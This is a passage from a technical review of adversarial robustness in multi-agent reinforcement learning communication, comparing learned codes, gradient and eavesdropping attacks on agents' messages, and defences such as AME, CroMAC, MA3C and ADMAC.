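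These agents chose the correct image from 4,096 candidates 68% of the time when half the symbols were hidden, compared with 6% for agents trained on a perfect channel. Both pairs scored 97% when no symbols were hidden. The speaker had learned to spread the same information over several symbols. The listener did about as well with five symbols hidden as an ordinarily trained listener did with one hidden.

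This is much easier than resisting false symbols, because the marker shows the listener which positions to ignore. Messages must differ in at least six positions to survive the loss of any five symbols, but surviving any five false symbols would take eleven, which is impossible in a ten-symbol message. An attacker could also choose which symbols to hide, whereas Vital and colleagues averaged over random choices. For agents trained on a perfect channel, hiding the first symbol could lower accuracy by around ten points more than hiding any other.

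### Learning a code together with the task

Engineers usually train agents as if the channel were perfect, then protect the messages with a standard error-correcting code. Tung, Kobus and colleagues instead trained the encoder and receiver together over a noisy channel in *Effective Communications* (2021). *Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2018) had already compared similar approaches.

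In Tung and colleagues' main task, a guide sees a grid containing a treasure, and a scout who sees nothing has to reach the treasure. At each step the guide uses the channel seven or ten times to tell the scout which of 16 moves to make. The standard alternative was the Hamming (7,4) code, which turns four bits into seven and corrects any single error. The jointly trained guide and scout needed fewer steps to reach the treasure than a pair using the Hamming code on all three channels, which flipped random bits, added Gaussian noise, or added noise with occasional strong bursts.

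The learned code did better partly because its errors were less harmful. If each bit flips with probability 0.2, two or more of the seven bits flip in 42% of steps, and the Hamming code then always decodes the wrong move. In an example from the paper, two bits flipped when the best move was two squares to the left, and the scout trained with the learned code moved one square diagonally to the left instead. The learned code evidently gave some similar moves similar codewords. Assigning neighbouring Hamming codewords to similar moves by hand also helped, but not as much.

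Tung and colleagues limited the average power of real-valued signals, and this limit has the same role as the range [−1, 1] above. In a separate test of sending four bits correctly, three learned codes outperformed the Hamming code by 1.24 to 3.70 decibels on average (3 decibels is about a factor of two in power). All these tests used random noise.

### Random changes and chosen changes

Suppose two messages of 100 numbers differ by 0.06 in every number, so they are 0.6 apart in the 2-norm. The channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. A receiver that picks the nearer message makes a mistake only if the noise moves the sent message at least 0.3 towards the other one, which is three standard deviations and happens about 0.1% of the time. But an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the infinity norm can turn one message into the other. Training with this noise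 would do little to move the two messages further apart.

Experiments on learned radio codes show the same problem. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, trained an encoder and decoder together to send one of 16 messages through Gaussian noise. Without an attack, this kind of system makes about as many errors as the Hamming (7,4) code. The attacker added one fixed pattern to every transmission without knowing the message. This pattern raised the error rate by orders of magnitude and did more damage than random jamming of the same power. Even a pattern designed on a different network and shifted randomly in time did more damage than jamming.

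The Hamming code made fewer errors than the learned code under both kinds of interference, and it made about the same number under each. The comparison favours the Hamming code somewhat, because Sadeghi and Larsson had designed the pattern to fool a neural network. But the distance between the Hamming code's codewords gives some protection against any pattern. Two codewords sent as −1s and 1s differ in at least three of seven positions, so they are at least $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ apart. If the receiver picks the nearest codeword, an attacker has to move the signal by at least 1.73 to cause an error. The attacker had a quarter of the signal's power, enough to move it by 1.32, so no attack could cause an error by itself, though a well-aimed one would leave little margin for the channel's noise.

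This protection also depends on the receiver, because a learned receiver can put the boundary between two well-spaced signals very close to one of them. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) finds that learned codes suffer more than conventional ones under attack, and proposes a system that uses adversarial training.

### Limiting the information in a message

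An encoder that transmits fewer irrelevant details has more room to separate the important ones. Ding, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, introduced MAGI, which trains messages to minimize

$$-I(Y; M) + \beta\, I(D; M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $M$ is the message representation, $Y$ is the chosen action, and $D$ contains the agents' features and the links between them. The first term rewards messages that help predict the action. The second penalizes everything else they reveal about $D$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. If car A only needs to know whether a road is busy, also encoding the colour of the approaching car increases the penalty without helping to predict the action.

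Neither term can be computed exactly, so MAGI uses bounds. Its network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each number in the message representation, then samples the number from it. The penalty grows as these Gaussians move away from a reference distribution that all agents share. A similar penalty applies to the choice of which neighbours to listen to.

The random draws blur nearby messages much as channel noise does, but the penalty can discourage the encoder from spacing them apart. If the reference were a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, moving two signals from ±1 to ±3 would raise the penalty on each from 0.5 to 4.5. MAGI's reference is a mixture of several Gaussians with learned centres, so messages can form separate groups with a smaller penalty. Ding and colleagues don't report the distances between messages, so MAGI's robustness may come mainly from discarding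 details that an attacker could exploit.

The attack added Gaussian noise to the agents' features and used PGD to choose which links to add or remove. Removing random links had done little harm. On five StarCraft maps, teams under this attack won 58% to 93% of games with the information penalty and 43% to 71% without it. The gain on each map was 15 to 24 percentage points. The following win rates are from one map, where the researchers also tried two other attacks.

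| Win rate under attack (%) | Noise on features, PGD on links | IG-JSMA: features and links | GUA: links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | 45.4 | 39.2 | 42.4 |
| MAGIC | 56.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| MAGI | 71.3 | 67.3 | 65.1 |

MAGI also beat TarMAC and MAGIC, two earlier systems that use attention, when there was no attack, so part of its lead here doesn't come from robustness. Only one of the attacks, IG-JSMA, deliberately changed the features that agents share, using gradients to decide what to alter. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about attacks on which agents communicate than about worst-case changes to their messages. In the paper's other experiments, MAGI's win rate on this map is 57.8%, and the difference may be due to the strength of the attacks.

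*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, September 2026), by contrast, trains messages to help predict the agents' next observations, which encourages encoders to include more information. Here, robustness means that agents still perform well after lossy compression of their messages. Compression is a fixed distortion, not one chosen by an attacker, so performing well under it is only weak evidence of resistance to attacks. Messages with more information could even be easier to attack, because more distinctions have to fit into the same range of values.

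### Hyperdimensional symbolic messages

In October 2026, Song and colleagues proposed getting the spacing from geometry instead of training. Two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. If both have length 1, they are about 1.41 apart. Herm, their system, assigns a random vector to each agent or object, each attribute such as health, and each end of a range of values. It combines the vectors with two operations:

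- Binding uses circular convolution to merge two vectors, such as "health" and "0.4", into one that resembles neither.
- Bundling adds vectors together, and the sum still resembles each of them.

To describe a soldier, the encoder binds each attribute to its value, bundles the results and binds the bundle to the soldier's identity. It then bundles the descriptions of everything the agent sees and adds a similar code for the agent's recent actions. To read one attribute, a program reverses the binding and looks for the closest value in the dictionary. The receiving agent can use messages without decoding them, by binding each one to its own message, weighting the messages by similarity and passing the result to a small trained network.

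Herm encodes nearby values as similar vectors. To encode a value a tenth of the way along a range, it takes the minimum's vector and replaces the first tenth of its entries with those of the maximum's vector. Neighbouring values on a ten-step scale are about 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for unrelated vectors. Bundling shrinks these distances. In a message of length 1 that contains 25 attribute–value pairs, changing one value by a single step moves the message by about 0.09, and replacing that value's vector with an unrelated one moves it by about 0.28.

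The table gives the success or win rates that Song and colleagues measured for Herm under FGSM at several scales.

| Task | No attack | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.3 | FGSM 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 4 | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| Hallway 5 | 100 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | 79.0 | 68.5 | 35.5 | 25.1 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | 67.2 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 18.6 |

Herm's results on Hallway are strong. CroMAC, the defence trained with interval bounds, fell from 99.3% to 16.2% on Hallway 4 at the smallest of these budgets. On the StarCraft maps, Herm lost more than half its wins at a budget of 0.3. One likely reason for the difference is that a Hallway message describes little more than positions, while a StarCraft message contains several attributes of every visible unit, so each fact takes up a smaller share of the vector.

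#### What longer messages protect against

Longer messages are an effective defence against random noise. Song and colleagues converted the messages of MAIC, an earlier system, into hyperdimensional form and tested them on Hallway. At the highest noise level, MAIC's success rate was 20.0% with its original messages, 44.6% with hyperdimensional messages of 256 numbers, 85.5% with 512 and 100% with 1,024.

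The same gain shouldn't be expected against an attacker, whose changes add up instead of cancelling. A match score measures how closely a message of length 1 matches the vector it should contain. If every number in the message changes randomly by about 0.3 of its typical size, the score shifts by about 0.019 with 256 numbers and 0.009 with 1,024. If an attacker chooses the sign of each change, the score shifts by about 0.24 in both cases. In a bundle of 25 pairs, each pair's score starts at only about 0.2, so the attacker could hide one pair completely.

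It is also unclear how much of Herm's robustness comes from its symbolic messages. Song and colleagues replaced the symbolic encoder with a trained neural one and kept the rest of the receiver's design. On the larger of two food-gathering maps, the symbolic version scored 96.1 without noise and 81.8 under heavy noise, while the neural version scored 74.3 and 60.3. Both lost about 14 points, as they did on the smaller map, so the symbolic messages improved the team's performance but barely changed the drop caused by noise. The researchers did not run this comparison under FGSM or PGD.

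Of the methods in this section that train or design an encoder for agents, Herm was tested most directly against worst-case changes to message contents. But the tests used at most five gradient steps and no learned attacker.

### When the sender is compromised

Wide spacing protects A only if an honest encoder produces the message and an attacker can move it only a little. Neither condition holds if the attacker controls the sender. Suppose car B sends 1 for a busy road and −1 for a clear one. An attacker on the channel with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can't make A confuse the two, but an attacker who controls B's software can send −1 when the road is busy. A receives a valid message, so rounding it to the nearest signal or correcting errors leaves it unchanged, and the wide spacing helps the false message arrive intact.

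An attacker can get the same result without tampering with the encoder by feeding false data to B's sensors. The encoder then accurately encodes the wrong situation. Vital and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding random noise to the images instead of the messages. Agents trained with hidden symbols did no better than the others, and both were about 50% accurate with 4,096 candidates.

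Spacing still helps if a compromised sender makes only small changes to its message, as the malicious vehicles in Tu and colleagues' experiments do. But in the threat model of Sun and colleagues, where an attacker can replace a message with anything, B's encoder offers no protection. A needs information from another source, such as its own camera or messages from C and D, to discover that B's message is false.

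## Comparison with certified message ensembles

A team's score under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance, because an untried attack might lower the score further. A certificate gives a lower bound, but only for attacks within its threat model.

The ablated message ensemble (AME), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, is certified against attackers who replace a minority of an agent's messages. Several papers compare it with trained defences, but they rank the defences differently, largely because they use different attackers.

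### How much a score depends on the attack

Standen and colleagues built an attack that uses gradients to choose both its targets and its message changes. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to every number in every incoming message. It adds up the sizes of these gradients for each message and selects the messages with the largest totals. It attacks the agent whose selected messages have the largest combined total, but only when that total passes a threshold. PGD then finds the change in 20 iterations, keeping its 2-norm at or below 1.

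The timing of the attacks seems to explain why, on the large Traffic Junction, the loss that discouraged a car's preferred action did much less damage than the one that steered it towards its worst action. Cars can only stop or go, so both losses push a message in the same direction, but their gradients differ in size. If a softmax over a car's action values puts 99% on one action, the first loss's gradient carries a factor of 0.01 and the second's a factor of 0.99. The first loss therefore leads the attacker to target cars whose values for stopping and going are almost equal, where changing the action does little damage. Consistent with this, the reward fell to −188.7 instead of −31.0 when the first loss was combined with a rule that attacks when the gap between a car's action values is large.

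The most damaging attack also varies between systems. The table compares cars that share raw observations with cars that use RIAL, a method in which agents learn to choose from a fixed set of messages (four here). Each attack covered about three quarters of the steps.

| Reward on the large junction | Shared observations | RIAL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | −28.2 | −25.8 |
| Attack when the ratio of best to worst action value is high | −29.2 | −32.8 |
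| Attack when the gap between best and worst is large | −261.1 | −26.7 |
| Gradient-based choice of target and moment, worst-action loss | −177.6 | −26.1 |

The first attack in the table, which is gradient-based and uses the worst-action loss, barely affects the cars that share observations but does the most damage to RIAL. In a predator-prey game with diagonal moves, it lowered RIAL's reward from 35.5 to 29.7, while six older timing rules left the reward at about 35 or higher. Testing only the older rules would have made the team seem robust.

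An attacker without the victims' weights can also do far more harm than random interference. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that only eavesdrops on a team before attacking it. The attacker records the agents' observations, 16-bit messages and actions, and trains a copy of each agent's policy to imitate the recorded behaviour. Because it never sees the team's reward, it assumes that the agents' usual behaviour is good for the team, and it earns reward when they take actions to which the copies assign low probability. A network then learns which message bits to flip, with a penalty for each flip, without interacting with the real team.

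Wu and colleagues compared this with flipping the same number of bits at random. In a game where predators can see nearby prey, random flips had almost no effect, however many bits they changed, but chosen flips made the predators ignore prey they could see. In tests on small physical robots, a speaker told a listener which coloured goal to reach. The listener's average score for contact with the goal was 0.34 under random flips and zero under chosen ones, though over only three episodes.

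They suggest defending with a parity bit, which shows whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. It would reveal any odd number of flipped bits, but an attacker could flip an even number. These experiments and those of Standen and colleagues show that random changes are a poor test and that one gradient attack isn't enough. Neither set of experiments includes a defended team, so they don't show how much a trained defence would lose to a better attack.

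### How AME makes a decision

AME trains its agents without an attacker. At each training step, an agent acts on its own history and $k$ messages drawn at random from the $N-1$ it receives. After deployment, the agent runs the same policy on every subset of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, it takes the action that the policy outputs most often. If they are continuous, it takes the median of the outputs in each dimension. Training takes no more computation than usual, but with ten agents and $k = 2$, each decision takes 36 passes through the network.

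Sun and colleagues designed AME for teams whose honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. Consider nine agents, of which two send false messages to car A. With $k = 2$, the eight messages form 28 pairs, and the pairs without a false message number

$$\binom{6}{2} = 15, \qquad \text{leaving } 28 - 15 = 13 \text{ that the attacker can influence.}$$

The median is then safe. Suppose each pair proposes a speed, and all 13 contaminated pairs propose one far above the rest. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 14th and 15th proposals both come from clean pairs, and the median lies halfway between them. The same holds if the false proposals are all too low, or if some are too low and others too high. In general, the median is safe if clean subsets make up more than half the total:

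$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

A discrete action needs at least 14 of the 28 votes. The attacker can influence only 13 pairs, so an action with 14 votes has at least one vote from a clean pair. The receiver can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false, although it must assume a value for $C$.

The next table gives the share of clean subsets for a team of nine. The median guarantee holds wherever the share is above 50%.

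| Messages per subset | One false message | Two false messages | Three false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| k = 2 | 75% | 54% | 36% |
| k = 3 | 63% | 36% | 18% |
| k = 4 | 50% | 21% | 7% |

Smaller subsets withstand more false messages, but each decision then uses less information. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the condition.

### What the certificate guarantees

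When an action gets enough votes, the certificate guarantees that at least one clean subset of messages would have led to it, but not that all the honest messages together would have.

Suppose all the messages are true, but only car B can see another car approaching the junction, and the policy stops whenever either message in a pair reports a car. B's message is in seven of the 28 pairs, so stopping gets seven votes and going gets 21. Car A drives into the junction, and the action passes the check easily, although a policy that read all eight messages would have stopped. Stopping wins the vote only if at least three of the eight senders report the car.

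An attacker can also decide which of the clean subsets' choices wins. If 13 clean pairs favour stopping and two favour going, the attacker can make its 13 pairs favour going. Going then wins by 15 votes to 13 and meets the threshold of 14, even though most clean pairs favoured stopping. Because each of the 13 contaminated pairs could switch from the winner to the runner-up, guaranteeing that an attack can't change the winner would require a lead of more than 26 votes, which is possible with 28 votes only if they are unanimous.

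Sun and colleagues extend the guarantee to total reward. If the winning action gets enough votes at every step, the total reward under attack is at least that of the worst unattacked run in which the agent acts on one random subset at each step. That run is the worst over all possible draws of subsets, so it could be much worse than the average. The result assumes the other agents' policies are fixed.

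They suggest estimating this worst case from runs during training, but ordinary runs would probably miss it. Suppose two of the 28 pairs favour a bad action, and the team fails if the agent takes it five times in a row. Random draws would produce that sequence about once in 540,000 attempts. An attacker that controls the other 13 votes could produce it every time, as in the example above.

For continuous actions, the certificate keeps each number in the chosen action within the range that clean subsets propose. Sun and colleagues give the example of clean messages that suggest driving at 40 or 50 mph, in which case 45 mph is also safe. Steering is less forgiving. If 14 pairs propose swerving left around an obstacle and 14 propose swerving right, the median is straight ahead. The paper acknowledges that actions inside the range can sometimes be unsafe, and its reward bound allows for this:

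$$\min_{\nu} \tilde{V}_{\nu} \;\ge\; V - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V$ is the unattacked value of acting on random subsets, and $\tilde V_\nu$ is the ensemble's value under attack $\nu$. Any two actions in the clean range differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in immediate reward, and the absolute differences in their next-state probabilities sum to at most $\epsilon_P$. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, with $\epsilon_R = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.02$, the attack can lower the value by at most 2.3 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the largest possible loss is 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 203, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 200. Like the Lipschitz bounds on reward, this bound becomes useless for long tasks unless the actions in the range have almost identical effects.

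Large teams have too many subsets to evaluate, so AME can draw $D$ of them at random. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. In the example with nine agents and two false messages, if five pairs are drawn at random, there is a 57% chance that most of them contain no false messages. The chance that this happens at every step of a 20-step episode is about one in 70,000.

### AME's own tests

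The published comparisons differ in who the attacker is and in whether AME's certificate applies.

| Experiments | Agents | What the attacker changes | Does AME's certificate apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 9 or 10 | up to three messages to one victim, replaced outright in the main tests | median guarantee holds for one or two; votes need checking |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 to 11 in the tasks whose team sizes matter below | every message, by a small amount | no |
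| Yu and colleagues | 5 | each message with probability p, often by a large amount | only if at most one of the four messages an agent receives is false |

Sun and colleagues tested AME mainly on FoodCollector, in which nine agents with short-range sensors tell one another where to find food, and InventoryManager, in which ten distributors share what customers have ordered. They set $k = 2$ and compared AME with undefended agents and with adversarially trained ones. The adversarial training alternated between training an agent and training two attackers to minimize its reward.

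Under attack, adversarially trained agents did no better than undefended ones. The rewards of both fell sharply, sometimes below that of an agent with no communication. AME's reward stayed close to its unattacked level with one or two false messages, as expected from the theory. With three, it was still higher than the rewards of the other two, although only 10 of the 28 message pairs in FoodCollector then contain no false message.

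Agents in both tasks send messages in a fixed format. In a third task, nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and share learned messages of 32 numbers. The attacker could set each number anywhere between −3 and 3. Adversarial training failed here too, while AME kept most of its precision. This result is more relevant to learned communication than the other two, though it comes from one small classification task.

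Sun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training failed because there were many agents, the agent couldn't know which channels were under attack, and the changes were large. These explanations seem plausible. With two false messages out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs of compromised senders, and an ordinary network has to learn from experience how to cope with all of them, whereas AME has a built-in voting rule.

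The comparison still puts adversarial training at a disadvantage. The experiments alternate training with a single set of learned attackers, which is the arrangement most likely to cycle or overfit. They don't include a varied population of attackers like MA3C's, or adversarial training of a receiver that takes a median of its messages. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the adversarially trained distributors received their messages in shuffled order. Without shuffling, an agent that always trained with the same two compromised senders could learn to distrust only those two.

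Another result suggests that voting isn't AME's only source of robustness. In FoodCollector, AME still earned much more than the undefended agent when it acted on one random pair of messages at each step. With a single pair there is no vote, and 46% of the pairs contain a false message. Part of the benefit must come from using only two messages at a time, so that the attacker often has no influence, or from having trained on two messages. A trained defence could do the same with little extra work by hiding random messages during training and after deployment.

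### When every message moves a little

Yuan and colleagues got nearly the opposite results when they tested CroMAC, which trains agents with interval bounds. Their attacker changes every message within a small infinity-norm budget. Each cell gives CroMAC's score and then AME's, both as percentages of episodes won or completed.

| CroMAC / AME (%) | Random changes | PGD | FGSM, main budget | FGSM, largest budget |
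|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 4x5x6 | 91 / 93 | 92 / 43 | 91 / 62 | 66 / 10 |
| Food gathering, three agents | 72 / 72 | 61 / 58 | 64 / 47 | 30 / 29 |
| Traffic Junction, slow | 46 / 13 | 31 / 15 | 37 / 12 | 32 / 13 |
| StarCraft, 1o10b_vs_1r | 64 / 52 | 53 / 51 | 59 / 38 | 34 / 43 |

The clearest result is in Hallway, where the two defences do equally well under random changes, but under PGD AME loses more than half its success rate and CroMAC loses none. The measured gap is even larger under the largest FGSM budget, but the standard deviations there are 39 points for CroMAC and 20 for AME.

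AME's certificate can't apply to this version of Hallway because it has only three agents. Each agent receives two messages, so the condition $C < (N-1)/2$ allows no false messages. With $k = 1$, there are two votes, which tie whenever they disagree. With $k = 2$, there is one vote, cast by a policy that reads every message, so AME is equivalent to an undefended agent. AME needs a team of at least four agents to guarantee anything against one false message.

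The StarCraft team has eleven agents, so AME could in principle withstand four replaced messages out of ten. But the attacker here alters all ten, leaving no clean subset. AME's poor scores show that it does badly when its assumption is false, which is a fair warning to anyone who expects attacks on every channel, but they don't contradict the certificate. Yuan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the scores, that the assumption is unreasonable in complex settings.

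AME's 43% win rate under the largest FGSM budget in StarCraft, though higher than CroMAC's, doesn't show that it resisted a strong attack especially well. AME won 38% of games on that map with no attack and between 38% and 52% across all the attacks, and it led here because CroMAC's win rate fell below its own. AME's low scores in Traffic Junction are also weak evidence about the attacks, since it scored 12% without an attack and between 8% and 15% across all of them. Hallway and the food-gathering task are the only tasks where AME worked well without an attack and did much worse under one.

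Gradient attacks may also not measure AME's robustness well. Most tiny changes to a message don't alter a majority vote, so the vote has no useful gradient. An attacker has to use the gradient of the policy that produces the votes, and a change that harms one subset's decision need not change the outcome. An attack designed for the vote might lower AME's scores further, on StarCraft as well as on Hallway. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training their attackers with reinforcement learning.

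### When attacks strike at random

In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared undefended agents, adversarially trained agents, AME, and their own defence, ADMAC. An ADMAC agent uses each message to score every possible action. It weights these scores by an estimate of how reliable the message is, then adds them to the scores it computes from its own history. The agent can therefore reduce the influence of a message that seems unreliable without discarding it.

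A classifier estimates whether a message is reliable from the agent's observation, its memory and the message itself. Yu and colleagues trained it on a mix of intact messages, random ones and ones altered using gradients. They labelled a message reliable if it gave the best action an above-average score, even if an attacker had altered it. This definition makes sense because an altered message does no harm if it still leads the agent to the right action.

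The tests used five agents in three tasks: collecting food, catching prey and hunting for treasure. The attacks added random noise, picked the worst of ten random messages, or used FGSM or PGD with large steps. Yu and colleagues call the changes unbounded, although the step sizes limit how much FGSM and PGD can change a message. They measured how long a team took to finish.

ADMAC had the best overall results. Under strong attacks, adversarially trained agents finished sooner than undefended ones. AME gave some protection, but it was slow even without an attack, which worsened its results throughout. Yu and colleagues explain that a consensus stops an agent from using information that only one teammate has. Treasure hunting depends entirely on such information, since each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it.

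The random attacks also often violate AME's condition. An agent in a team of five receives four messages, so $C$ can be at most 1. But two or more of the messages are false in 5% of steps at $p = 0.1$, 35% at $p = 0.3$ and 69% at $p = 0.5$.

Adversarial training helped here but failed in Sun and colleagues' tests. The task alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since both papers include a food-collecting task. The attacker probably matters more. Yu and colleagues' attacks are designed to make the best action less likely at the current step, while Sun and colleagues trained their attacker to minimize a particular victim's reward over the whole episode, so it can exploit the agent's weaknesses over many steps. Yu and colleagues' smaller team of agents may also have made adversarial training easier.

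ADMAC's advantage depends on the receiver being able to judge a message's reliability. A version with a perfect classifier performed best, and the actual version came closest to it on tasks where its classifier was most accurate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that judging reliability is hard when messages carry unique information. An attacker who knew how the classifier worked could also look for false messages that it would classify as reliable. The tests used attacks that differed from those in the classifier's training, but they targeted the agent's action and weren't specifically designed to fool the classifier.

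AME also served as a baseline in the MA3C experiments and in the 2025 tests of DMAC by Ma and colleagues.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

If an attacker can alter every message slightly, training agents to handle small changes is the better choice. Adversarial training, smoothness penalties and CroMAC are all meant to help agents make the right decision from messages that remain mostly intact. AME has no clean subset of messages to rely on in this case and can perform very badly, as it did in Hallway.

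AME is the stronger choice if an attacker can completely replace a few messages and the team is large enough for honest messages to overlap. Training against small changes doesn't teach a receiver to resist an entirely false message, and the adversarial training that Sun and colleagues tried against replaced messages didn't work. AME's advantage shrinks when only one teammate knows something important. If the number of false messages varies unpredictably, a fixed $C$ is hard to justify, and weighting messages by reliability looks more promising if the receiver can check them in some way.

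None of these experiments compares the two kinds of defence on equal terms. Sun and colleagues tested AME, and Yuan and colleagues tested CroMAC, against the attacker each was designed for. The first study compared AME with a weak trained defence, and the second tested AME without its guarantee. A fair comparison would use at least nine agents and test every defence both when the attacker slightly changes all messages and when it completely replaces a few. It would also train a new attacker against each finished defence, since an attack that works on one may miss the weaknesses of another.

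Combining defences may be more useful than choosing between them. Sun and colleagues propose removing suspicious messages before AME votes. For each message, they compute the action a policy would take on that message alone and measure its distance from the median action. In a test with eight senders, the two compromised ones stood out clearly. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest safe subset size $k$ is 5, but it rises to 8 if the filter removes one false message. If the filter removes an honest message instead, three false messages remain among 28, only 35% of the eight-message subsets contain no false messages, and the guarantee no longer holds.

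DMAC and AME would also complement each other. AME works well only if several senders provide similar information, and DMAC trains a team to send information by more than one route. A team trained with DMAC should produce more agreement among AME's subsets.

A further combination would extend the certificate to an attacker that replaces two of A's eight messages and changes the other six by at most $\varepsilon$. For each of the 28 pairs of messages, A could use interval bounds to check that the policy's choice stays the same when both messages change by up to $\varepsilon$, and count only the votes that pass. If 14 of these votes agree, at least one comes from a pair with no replaced message, and the policy would have chosen the same action from that pair before the small changes. The 28 checks would take about as much computation as 56 ordinary passes through the network.

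Adding a smoothness penalty or adversarial training to a message ensemble could increase the number of stable votes. For continuous actions, a Lipschitz bound would limit how much small changes to the messages can widen the range of clean actions. If each number in the action has a constant of 0.5, changes of 0.1 can widen the range by at most 0.05 at each end. None of the comparisons described here tests such a combination.

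## Performance lost when messages are not attacked

A deployed team may spend most of its time under no attack, and a defence can lower its performance during that time. The clean loss is $U - D$, where $U$ is the undefended team's score and $D$ is the defended team's score, both measured without an attack. It is negative if the defence improves the score.

The seriousness of a clean loss depends on how well the team would do with no messages at all. Suppose $U = 95$ and $D = 90$. If a team that can't communicate scores $S = 20$, the defended team keeps

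$$\frac{D-S}{U-S} = \frac{70}{75} \approx 93\%$$

of the benefit of communication. If $S = 90$, it keeps none, and its receivers may simply be ignoring their messages. Sun and colleagues plot the reward of a non-communicating agent beside AME's. The CroMAC experiments of Yuan and colleagues include a team without messages, which did worst on every task. The main MA3C comparison has no such baseline.

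### Clean scores in shared perception

In the four-vehicle system of Tu and colleagues, ordinary training gave an AP of 89.93 when no messages were attacked. Training against one attacker raised this by 0.16 points, while training against two and three attackers lowered it by 0.22 and 0.38 points. The largest loss is about a twentieth of the 7.74 points gained, with ordinary training, by going from two vehicles to four.

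Tu and colleagues give one score per system, without error bars. The evaluation set has almost 97,000 frames, but they come from continuous drives at ten per second, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical. A large test set also doesn't show how much the score would change if the same system were trained again from a different starting point. The results are good evidence that the performance loss is small when messages are not attacked, but not that training against one attacker caused the gain of 0.16.

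Median fusion lowered the score more, by 0.08 points with two vehicles, 2.81 with four and 2.19 with six. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the information that a median discards. A softened median lowered the score by only 0.26 points with four vehicles, but it raised the score under attack from 52.31 to 61.37, while the ordinary median raised it to 67.70.

### Clean scores of communicating teams

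These are the unattacked success rates from the MA3C experiments of Yuan and colleagues.

| Success rate with no attack (%) | Hallway, 2 corridors | Hallway, 3 corridors | StarCraft, 3 agents | StarCraft, 11 agents | Gold Panner, 4 regions | Gold Panner, 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 81 | 63 | 88 | 82 |
| Random noise | 100 | 99 | 88 | 60 | 88 | 85 |
| Single attacker | 52 | 67 | 84 | 57 | 86 | 82 |
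| Population, no diversity rule | 98 | 66 | 86 | 62 | 86 | 81 |
| MA3C | 94 | 97 | 86 | 62 | 87 | 82 |
| AME | 100 | 98 | 81 | 60 | 23 | 0 |

When messages are not attacked, MA3C loses an average of 1 point, compared with 6 for training against a population of attackers without the diversity rule, 14 for training against a single attacker and 25 for AME. Training with random noise gained 1 point.

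Nearly all of the single attacker's loss comes from Hallway. With three corridors, as with two, some runs learned almost nothing, as shown by the standard deviation of 47 points, about the largest possible for an average of 67%. This is less worrying than a policy that is always slightly worse, because a designer can spot a failed run without attacking it and train another, though this takes more computation.

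AME's loss in Gold Panner has a different cause. Only one of the three agents can see the gold at the start, and the other two need its message. If $k = 1$, each of those two acts on one of its two messages at random during training, so they both use the useful message on only a quarter of the steps. The two-corridor Hallway has only two agents, so AME leaves out no messages and loses no performance.

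Whether a loss in performance without attacks is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. On the two-corridor Hallway, MA3C loses 6 points without an attack and gains 82 under the test attackers, so it improves average performance if attacks occur in more than about 7% of episodes. On the StarCraft map with 11 agents, it loses 1 point and gains 5, so the threshold is one episode in six. In Gold Panner, AME did worse than no defence, both with and without attacks.

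In the CroMAC experiments, the unattacked scores were as follows.

| Success or win rate with no attack (%) | Hallway 4x5x6 | Food gathering, three agents | Traffic Junction, slow | StarCraft, 1o10b_vs_1r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroMAC | 93 | 71 | 31 | 65 |
| AME | 98 | 77 | 12 | 38 |

Yuan and colleagues plot learning curves for CroMAC and for full, undefended communication, and describe the two methods as comparable when messages are not attacked. AME did slightly better than CroMAC on the first two tasks and much worse on the others.

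The StarCraft map in this table is also the 11-agent map in the MA3C experiments. In those experiments, AME won 60% of unattacked games, compared with 38% in this table, and the undefended team won 63%. AME could therefore lower the win rate in unattacked games on this map by as little as 3 points or as much as 25, depending on the implementation, the shared information or the tuning.

Scores measured without attacks don't reflect some drawbacks, such as AME's extra computation for each decision and DMAC's heavier use of channels in predator-prey.

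### How small a loss the experiments can detect

Both studies used five runs per method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so only a difference of more than about 7 points can be clearly distinguished from variation between runs. Detecting a loss of 2 points would take around 50 runs per method. MA3C's six losses without attacks range from −5 to 6 points, and none is clearly different from zero.

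Taken alone, even the single attacker's 48-point loss on the two-corridor Hallway could be due to chance. If both methods were equally likely to fail, all the failures would occur in the defended method's runs 22% of the time if two of the ten runs across both methods failed, and 8% of the time if three did. Similar failures with three corridors make chance a less likely explanation.

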